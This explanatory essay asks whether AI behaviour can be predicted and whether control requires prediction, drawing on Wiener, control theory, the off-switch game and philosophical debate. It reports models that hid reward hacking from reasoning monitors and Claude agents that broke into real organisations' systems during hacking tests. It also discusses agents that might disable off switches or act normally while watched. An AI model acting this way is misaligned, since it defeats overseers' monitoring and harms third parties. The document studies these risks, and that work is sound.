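By contrast, researchers had predicted the behaviour in Google's case from October 2026. The case concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the scoring process had access to the model's written reasoning, so mentioning a hack there could lower the model's score. Over the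 run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the omissions. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

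Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same effect in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A penalty on mentioning hacks gives a model more reason to stop mentioning them than to stop hacking, so anyone who knew that the scoring process had access to the model's reasoning could have predicted the direction of the change, though probably not its size.

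### Scattered failures and consistent ones

Even if nobody can predict when a model will fail, it would help to know whether its failures will have anything in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its answers average 10, so its error is all variance. Someone who has watched both models for a while can predict the first model's next mistake exactly. She can predict how often the second model will answer too high, but not whether its next answer will be.

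The researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely scattered. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

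The clearest finding was that variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors varied more. This comparison reduces the effect of difficulty but does not quite remove it. A model that reasons at length may be able to reach several plausible wrong answers to a question, where a model that reasons briefly can reach only the obvious one. In that case, the variation comes partly from the question.

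Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more scattered errors on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, the consistent part of their error (bias) fell much faster than the scattered part (variance). Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

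*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online by RobertM, argues that this forecast doesn't follow. The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the errors. A model with almost no bias and only slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it would nearly always do what it was trying to do. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question. The critique adds that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and that a small model that misses the target because it lacks skill isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

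The objection about the ratio is correct, and it matters for prediction. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8. Error-incoherence is 20% for the small model and 80% for the larger one, but variance has fallen from 20 to 0.8, so the larger model is far more predictable by any ordinary standard. In reply to the critique, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a better name for what they measured, and agreed that some of their writing had overstated what it implied for superintelligence.

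This criticism applies less to the finding about length, because that finding holds within a single model and between attempts of similar accuracy. The finding also suggests that agents will be harder to predict, since they do long tasks. Developers can reduce scatter in answers by running a model several times and averaging the results, which in one experiment cut the variance in proportion to the number of runs. But they can't average away an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The experiments are also not evidence against a hidden goal, because none of them was designed to give a model a reason to act on one.

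### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took actions that nobody had authorised.

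Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents is the most detailed account of why such incidents happened. Each model had to find hidden text on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

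In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and said that the models appeared to believe the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning about whether the systems were real was biased, and that they pursued their task recklessly. Its first explanation understated the models' role in the incidents, even though the company had complete records of what they did and wrote.

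The restarts also show how much chance was involved. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, which looked like good judgement, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it. It was much less likely to continue when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A forecaster who knew these models well could have given odds on what they would do, but could not have reliably predicted one run from another.

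Anthropic's tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When its researchers built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two independent runs would have a 96% chance of exposing the behaviour. Anthropic already knew of the general tendencies. It had reported that one Claude model talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and that another searched for users' login details while working on a task. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were a more severe form of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment.

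These incidents were not foreseen, though they probably could have been. A tester who knew the models' earlier behaviour could reasonably have asked what they would do if a hacking exercise had no permitted solution and they had access to the internet. The misconfiguration was the kind of engineering mistake that companies expect to make occasionally. But nobody would have guessed from the earlier, milder cases how far Mythos 5 would go.

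Newer models did better in the reconstructed exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world. A model that behaves recklessly when it correctly identifies a simulation may be careful outside it, or it may have learned to call any situation a simulation when doing so helps it complete the task.

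### Whether prediction improves as models grow

Developers can now forecast a planned model's loss well, and an existing model's success on familiar kinds of question fairly well. If they have named a behaviour and know what requests to expect, they can usually estimate the danger of the worst request to within a factor of ten. They can't reliably forecast how a new kind of training will change a model's behaviour elsewhere, or what an agent will do over many hours in untested circumstances.

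Prediction seems to be improving for any fixed task but getting harder for the tasks people actually give to AI systems. Larger models have a lower error overall, and their successes are easier to predict when they answer directly. But companies now sell systems that reason at length and act for hours. Zhou and colleagues' predictor lost most of its accuracy on this kind of work, and Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter there. Both studies used models released by mid-2025, so more capable systems may be more or less predictable. If models also become better at recognising tests, forecasts based on tests will become less reliable, even where the models themselves are consistent.

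A test that reproduces a model's surprising behaviour does not by itself show that the behaviour was foreseeable, because people who already know what the model did know which of millions of possible tests to write. Betley and colleagues' survey was a fairer check, because the experts had to judge the results before they knew which were real, and they judged badly. If developers published lists of predictions before testing each new model, others could see whether developers were getting better at predicting.

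Like the study of AlphaZero's concepts, most successful methods need a finished model, so they can help a company decide whether to release a model but not whether to build it. Scaling laws work before training, but they predict how well the model will guess the next fragment of a text and can't tell a company whether it will break into someone's computer.

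## Whether control requires prediction

An AI's operators might be able to stop it when it goes wrong even if nobody can predict what it will do over many hours. According to Step 3 of the argument for caution, they cannot, because people need foresight to keep control. Two pioneers of computing argued over a version of this claim in the journal *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

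The exchange began with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but thought they might do so only after it had finished. His example was a driver who hits a wall before she can react to seeing it. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so if she takes a second and a half to react, it travels 45 metres before she touches the brake.

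Wiener added that the power to intervene is useless without the information to decide when to use it. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles, but they can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs. The owner of an automatic bottle factory can stop it on any day, but if he learns six months too late that the bottles aren't selling, the unsold stock may bankrupt him. People who can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener concluded, "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

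Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener that September. Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from experience, and Wiener had used such programs as examples of machines that escape their makers' complete control. Samuel insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" two decades later.

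Samuel's reply concerns where a machine's intentions come from, and Wiener's warning doesn't depend on that. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Samuel's premise is also weaker for machines that learn. According to Wiener, checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, so the programmers can't have put in the winning moves.

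But Wiener's warning is narrower than step 3. He worried about operators who notice a machine's errors too late or react too slowly, so his warning doesn't apply to operators who can't predict the machine but can notice its errors and react in time.

### Correcting errors without forecasting them

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and turns it off when the room is warm enough. Engineers call this feedback control, because the result of each action helps determine the next. The thermostat responds the same way to an open window as to a cold front, so its designer doesn't have to foresee either.

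The drawback is that the room must get a little too cold before the heating comes on. The size of the error depends on how fast it grows and how long the correction takes:

largest error ≈ speed of the error × delay in correcting it

If the room cools by 2°C an hour and the heating takes six minutes to respond, the temperature drops about 0.2°C too far. Wiener's driver also responds after a delay, but her error grows at 30 metres a second.

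A regulator can do better by responding to the cause of an error than to the error itself. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. Her brain can raise her heat production when her blood cools, but normally her skin detects the cold air and she produces more heat before her blood cools. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation, whereas control by cause can in principle be perfect. Even control by cause doesn't require the cow to forecast the weather, because her skin detects cold that has already arrived.

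A regulator also needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose a reservoir keeper wants the water level to stay constant. Each night's rain raises it by 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm, and each morning she drains some water. The table shows the net change in the level, in centimetres.

| Rain | Drain 0 | Drain 1 | Drain 2 | Drain 3 |
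|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

With all four responses she can always bring the change back to zero. If her valve can drain only 0 or 1 cm, no rule will give her the same result every day. The best she can do is to reduce the four disturbances to two outcomes, for instance by draining nothing after 0 or 2 cm of rain and 1 cm after 1 or 3 cm, so that the level always changes by either 0 or +2. In general, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. An online article, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the rule in logarithms, with an extra term:

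V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. For example, the water level in a very wide reservoir hardly rises when it rains.

The keeper doesn't have to forecast the rain, but she does have to know how much has fallen and have a response to match. Someone overseeing an AI that can go wrong in millions of ways may not need a different response for each one. The division rule assumes that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, and an off switch may break that assumption. If a machine is harmless whenever it is off, switching it off deals with every fault. The switch is a crude control because it also stops the useful work, and it fails if the harm continues afterwards, as it would if the AI had already copied itself to another computer.

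### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's title suggests that a regulator must contain a model of whatever it controls, which would be bad news for anyone hoping to control a mind they can't understand. Their theorem concerns a system with various possible states, a regulator that responds to them, and the outcomes that result. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning that they vary as little as possible. The proof is short:

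1. Suppose the best regulator sometimes gives one response to a certain state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes.
2. It could use the response with the more common outcome more often. The outcomes would then vary less, so it wasn't the best regulator after all.
3. All the responses that the best regulator gives to any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
4. Only one of them is needed. The simplest of the best regulators gives exactly one response to each state.

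Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because a fixed rule connects its responses to the system's states. The reservoir keeper's rule of draining as much water as has fallen is a model in this sense.

People usually mean more than this by a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) points out that building a model normally involves reconstructing a system's variables from partial information, and that if Conant and Ashby meant this, their claim is "simply false". They prove only that the best regulator behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then chosen a response. He proposes an extra condition under which a regulator really would have to build a model internally.

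The fixed rule can also be trivial. "Switch it off, whatever it is doing" assigns one response to every state, and it satisfies the theorem where it gives the most constant outcome, although someone could follow it without knowing anything about the machine. Low entropy also does not mean that the result is good, since a faulty thermostat that held a bedroom at exactly 45°C would count as a perfect regulator.

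More recent work supports a weaker connection between control and models. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks apparently without a model. They show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model. This result concerns how we can describe a successful regulator, and it doesn't require the regulator to make forecasts.

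### Is prediction the basic problem?

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that fit ours. They argue that we cannot know an AI is aligned without knowing what kinds of results it will work towards, so every solution to alignment presupposes a solution to prediction.

They accept that nobody needs to predict each output. Knowing a system's goal can be enough, as it is for forecasting that Deep Blue will win, but they argue that we have no independent way to learn a modern AI's goal. If a "goal" is just a summary of what a system tends to do, then knowing the goal already means being able to predict the system. If the system acquires its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one, like the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. They grant that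 writing a goal directly into the program would solve the problem, but consider this a fantasy for the kinds of system likely to reach human-level intelligence.

They also argue that certain prediction is impossible. No intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. But if a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether the system would do harm, the system could run the algorithm on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. So no such algorithm can exist.

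Some facts about what an AI will do don't depend on how its deliberation turns out. A chess engine has to search to find its next move, but if it considers only legal moves, we can be certain beforehand that the move will be legal. Similarly, we can be certain that an AI won't do harm if no harmful action is open to it, as with a program confined by a web browser, though an AI that talks to people is harder to confine.

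Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument doesn't rule out forecasts that are only probable, since people often predict their own decisions with confidence. They cite the good regulator theorem against such forecasts. They take it to mean that anything able to control an AI must have the same structure as the AI, and so would be about as complex and perhaps as dangerous. But the theorem describes the simplest of the best possible regulators, not every adequate one. Even that regulator may respond the same way to millions of different states, so it needn't share the system's structure, just as a thermostat with two settings doesn't have the structure of the weather.

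Nobody can be confident an AI is safe without predicting something about it, but it may be enough to predict that the AI will stop when people tell it to. That prediction is about a general trait, so it can be correct even when nobody knows the AI's next action or the plan behind it.

### A robot with a reason to leave its switch alone

Some researchers have tried to design agents that let people switch them off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to do this by adjusting an agent's goals. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this approach at most produced an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The game in that paper formalizes Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are never sure what people want.

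A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. Its goal is the same as hers, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The last column shows what waiting is worth if she is wrong 5% of the time.

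| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a fully rational human to decide, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. She switches it off only when the action would harm her, which is when the robot would want to stop. The robot has to treat her decision as evidence about what she wants. If it thought the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of its other two choices, acting at once or switching itself off.

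If the human can make mistakes, the robot in this example should wait for her only if she is wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 99% confident does better to bypass a human who errs 5% of the time. Bypassing the human is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns about the human's preferences from what she communicates, and if she is imperfectly rational, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

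Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure of everything, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Wiener thought a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and compared it to a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master. The off-switch game is a partial answer, because even a very intelligent agent has a reason to defer to someone who knows something it doesn't. But that reason gets weaker as the agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, get the information it needs from them and then decide for itself. This would do little harm if the robot were right about people's wishes. A robot that is confident but wrong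 is dangerous, because it has the same reason to ignore the switch and people need the switch more.

The human in the game doesn't have to predict the robot's plan. She only has to judge it when the robot presents it, though she may be unable to if the plan relies on facts she doesn't have. The designers do have to predict whether the robot will have the right aim and the right amount of doubt, because the game assumes both and training may not produce either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's question of how to tell what a system has learned therefore applies here too, though it is narrower. Developers can investigate it by interrupting a system in many different situations, as long as the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

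### When correction can replace forecasting

People can control something they can't predict if four conditions hold:

- They can see the errors.
- The errors grow slowly compared with the time people need to respond.
- People can reverse the damage.
- The errors don't come from an agent that anticipates being corrected.

A thermostat's job meets all four. A superintelligence might break any of them, and some AI systems already do so on occasion.

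Wiener's patient with ataxia shows what happens when errors are invisible. The Claude models that attacked real companies during tests in 2026 worked for hours, which was long enough for someone to switch them off, but only if that person knew there was a reason to. A superintelligence's errors could be much harder to see, even if it didn't try to hide them. If it recommended an economic policy that no economist fully understood, people might not recognise the harm for years.

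Speed is already a problem with ordinary software. An agent that takes 100 actions a second will take 60,000 in the ten minutes its operators need to discuss whether to stop it. But a faster mind doesn't make concrete set or crops grow any faster, so a plan that depends on new factories leaves people more time to respond than one that needs only computers.

Whether an agent's actions can be reversed depends more on what it can reach than on how intelligent it is. Engineers can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Wiener saw that irreversible harm rules out learning by trial and error in some fields. He thought that a machine for running a nuclear war could never learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough experience. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and it might then win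 on points while destroying everything they wanted to protect. A superintelligence could make it harder to keep actions reversible by finding irreversible ones that people don't know are possible.

Anticipation is the most serious difficulty, because an agent that expects correction and wants to avoid it can deliberately break the other three conditions. It could behave normally while people are watching, wait until it could act faster than they could respond, and then do something they couldn't undo. A thermostat doesn't face this problem, because the weather doesn't anticipate correction. People and companies do, but none of them is far more capable than everyone who might correct it.

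An agent that anticipates correction and welcomes it would have the opposite effect. It could report its own errors before anyone noticed them, slow down when its operators fell behind and ask permission before doing anything irreversible. Step 3 is false as a general rule, because people can control many things without predicting their behavior. But before people lost the ability to switch off a superintelligence, they would still need to predict whether it would accept correction.

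## The reply that every powerful agent is unpredictable

Many critics of the argument for caution accept step 1, but reply that nobody can foresee what children, scientists, companies or governments will do either. People accept these agents and often value them for their surprises. If unpredictability alone counted against creating something, it would count against having children.

### Surprise as part of ability

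The mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

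The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* objects that this changed the subject, because Lovelace wrote about originating things, not surprising people. The two do differ, since a coin toss can surprise us without originating anything. But someone deciding whether to build a machine cares about its surprises, whether or not they are original.

Surprises that come from hurried calculation would disappear with more care, so they hardly show that machines are unpredictable. Turing gave a better example, a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers by studying its earlier ones. An observer with a copy of the program could have predicted them, but only by working through its steps.

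Turing expected people to know even less about machines that learn. A machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent, especially if it came from a well-tried design. He suggested that intelligent behaviour is a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation. On this view, some unpredictability comes with intelligence, and experience with a design reduces it.

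Wolfram sees a harsher trade-off. In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, a *Reason* magazine interview, Katherine Mangu-Ward asked him how people might spoil the benefits of AI. He answered that an AI will sometimes do things we didn't want, but that if we restrict it to what we can predict, it "can't do very much".

His reason is that a program is worth running only if we don't already know what it will do. Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, adds that a program that does anything unforeseeable tends to do many unforeseeable things, because of computational irreducibility. One of his examples is a tiny machine that seems to add 1 to any number. It is right for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

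This trade-off applies to a program's exact output, and much less to whether the output will be right. People use a calculator because they don't know what 4,817 × 3,962 is, but they can be sure it will display the correct product. Wolfram describes a similar case, a cellular automaton that always ends with twice as many coloured cells as it started with. It produces patterns that look random before it finishes, but he can show from its rule that they never spread too far and always settle down. So people can sometimes guarantee a result even when the behaviour that leads to it is complicated. He doesn't expect such guarantees for neural networks, which he compares to trained wild animals.

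### Children and descendants

Deutsch thinks unpredictability is essential to being a person. He points out that engineers improved chess programs by increasingly limiting their search to moves likely to win. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that creates new explanations as people do, would need to be free of such limits. It could choose to lose at chess, or stop mid-game and invent a different game.

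Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call a process "unprestatable" if nobody can predict even the range of possible outcomes. A casino can't predict a roulette spin but can list its 37 possible results, whereas nobody in 1800 could have listed the occupations of the year 2000. An AGI would be unpredictable in this stronger sense if, as Deutsch believes, nobody can rule out any of its thoughts in advance.

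He concludes that creating an AGI would be like raising a child. Building one that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life, and the victim would be entitled to rebel. Gizmodo quotes an earlier essay in which he warned that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He would instead give AGIs full human rights and a place in human culture. He accepts that they could be very dangerous, but only in the way that people are.

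Deutsch does not extend this to present AI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AI, considered as a program, the opposite of AGI. He sees nothing wrong with narrowing what a present-day system can do. A company could therefore accept his whole theory and still restrict its models heavily, but it would need a way to tell when a model had become a person. Deutsch offers little help with this, because he thinks that we will know an AGI when we see one but that testing for one may do harm.

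Deutsch's claim that it is seriously wrong to create a thinker and then shackle it also gives people a reason to hesitate before creating an AGI. If they must not constrain it once it exists, they have to settle their doubts beforehand. Deciding not to create one wrongs nobody, just as a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Robin Hanson compares AI with our distant descendants, whose values, he argues, would differ greatly from ours even without AI. Cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived for 80 years would see as much cultural change as now takes 4,000 years. The old would live alongside younger people who were more powerful and didn't share their values. In Hanson's view,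 those who want AI to keep our values permanently are asking for something that no generation could have expected from its descendants. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by our lack of knowledge.

In an essay from his series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences deserve fear. If Bob differs from his neighbours in liking murder, they have good reason to keep him away from power. Hanson's forecast also doesn't make AI safer. If our human descendants will have values that would horrify us even after full reflection, we should worry about them too.

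Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost any creature, even one that wants to fill the world with suffering, is glad that its makers didn't give it different values. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection, for instance after hearing why later people abolished slavery. Perhaps they would, but Hanson thinks that values change mainly through competition and chance, not through good reasons, and if so, the Greeks would have less reason to be glad.

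### What makes people's unpredictability tolerable

These writers differ about what AI is, but their views support a common argument:

1. Children, scientists, companies and states do things that nobody foresaw.
2. Much of their value comes from the abilities that make them unpredictable.
3. People don't treat this unpredictability as a sufficient reason to prevent such agents from existing.
4. It therefore isn't a sufficient reason to hold back from building AI.

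Line 4 follows only if AI shares whatever makes the other agents' unpredictability tolerable. At least six things make it tolerable, and AI may lack each of them to some degree.

People share a nature, so a mother who can't predict her daughter's opinions still knows that the girl will need food and sleep and will probably want friends. Hanson thinks this is less reassuring than it seems. He notes that cultures vary enormously, and that people who expect human descendants to share their values "can't explain much about why". He also expects companies to design AIs to think roughly as people do, so that they fit into jobs that people now hold. Carlsmith objects that a system can learn to do a job without acquiring the values of the people who did it before. Hanson's evidence of cultural change also comes from a single species whose biology stayed nearly the same, so it doesn't measure how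 much values could vary in a mind without that biology.

Rough equality of power limits the harm that any one person can do. Even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few neighbours together can overpower him. States are much less equal, and people worry more about their unpredictability, which is partly why states maintain armies and sign treaties. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, expects AIs to restrain one another. He argues that there is no best possible computational system, so no single AI could dominate for good. But a better program can be possible without anyone running it, and he admits that AI could remain centralised in the shorter term.

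A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay supports Wolfram's hope by observing that clever people have never banded together against everyone else. Clever people have different interests, and AIs might too. Another reader answers that the result could be the same for humans even if the AIs didn't unite. History gives this some support, since rivalry between the European empires did little to protect the peoples they colonised.

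Powerful people also depend on others. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, and a company needs customers. Nobody can prove that a person in charge won't do something "crazy", as Wolfram says, but people take some comfort from the thought that their leaders would suffer the consequences with them. An AI might not, since it wouldn't go hungry if it ruined the harvest. Defenders of the comparison can answer that AI needs chips and electricity, which people supply, and Deutsch suggests that courts could fine a criminal AGI and so reduce its access to such resources. AI does depend on people at present, but it would depend on them less as AI systems took over running power stations and factories. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would still bind AIs that held most of the physical force.

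People think and act at similar speeds, so a court or a newspaper can usually catch up with a dishonest official. A much faster AI might stay ahead of them. Deutsch replies that any technology that speeds up an AI will speed up human thought too, and writing and calculators have sped it up in the past. But an investigator with a fast assistant still has to read its report and decide whether to believe it. To keep pace without handing over that decision, she would need a faster brain, and AI may well become much faster before anyone can speed up a brain.

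Unlike a person, an AI can be copied. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an AI with backups could not make a credible promise, because no punishment would threaten it. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions, and that using a copy to escape punishment is like a gangster sending subordinates to commit his crimes, which courts already know how to deal with.

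Copying also changes how failures are distributed, which neither of them discusses. Suppose a forged order would deceive one human clerk in a hundred. An office with 100 clerks can expect one of them to obey it, and the other 99 may notice. If the office instead runs 100 copies of one AI that all respond alike, and the forgery has a 1% chance of deceiving that AI, the average number of failures is still one. But there is a 99% chance that no copy obeys and a 1% chance that all of them do, which leaves nobody to raise the alarm. Copying also has an advantage over employing clerks, because a test of one copy is informative about all the others and a repair to one can repair them all.

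Finally, societies have had centuries to develop courts, elections, audits and other ways of restraining people. Hanson and Deutsch expect existing law to restrain AIs too. Wolfram is less confident. He says people evolved alongside nature and had a very long time to learn to live with its surprises, but with AI we are starting from scratch. He also points out that legislators can amend a law when it produces a bad result, whereas AIs that ran everything according to a fixed set of principles would have no way to recognise a bad result as an error. Existing institutions also improved largely by trial and error, which was possible because societies survived the bad kings and bank failures that exposed the institutions' weaknesses.

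All six differences would be large for a superintelligence. Most are smaller for the AI of 2026, which still depends on people and has only the power they give it. The exceptions are copying and speed, because companies already run many fast copies of each model.

Any capable agent may be somewhat unpredictable, but that doesn't make the unpredictability harmless. Wolfram compares future AIs to the weather and expects surprises, perhaps including an AI equivalent of a hurricane. Hurricanes are unpredictable by nature, and towns in their path build sea walls for protection. Wolfram hopes people can arrange civilisation so that the surprises "don't fundamentally matter", and arranging it that way would be a form of caution. Unlike the weather, AI is also something people can choose not to build.

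It would not be absurd, either, to be cautious about every powerful agent that nobody can predict. Constitutions limit presidents' terms, and banks require two signatures for large payments. Parents can accept an unpredictable baby partly because a baby can't do much damage. They let the child use knives and later drive as they learn how far they can trust her. The comparison with children therefore supports starting with weak AI systems and extending their powers gradually. It shows that unpredictability alone is not enough to rule out AI, but it does not support building an agent far more powerful than its makers from the start.

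### How much predictability is worth

Predictability comes in degrees, so there are options between an AI that nobody can predict and one that can't do very much. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field for measuring and increasing predictability. It argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, and illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F.

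All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy the weather is. Predicting C's or D's success requires knowing both. E and F fail in patterns that no simple rule captures. A passenger who looks out of the window can decide sensibly whether to travel with A or B, but cannot tell whether a trip with F is likely to succeed.

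The framework defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can achieve within a given budget of data and computing power. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose every journey either succeeds or fails, and that F's failures look random. The best forecast is then 0.625 every time, and its average error is

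0.625 × (1 − 0.625)² + 0.375 × (0 − 0.625)² ≈ 0.23.

If windingness completely determined whether A succeeded, the error for A would be 0. The budget matters because someone with better instruments or more data might find a pattern in F's failures, which would make F more predictable even though the car hadn't changed.

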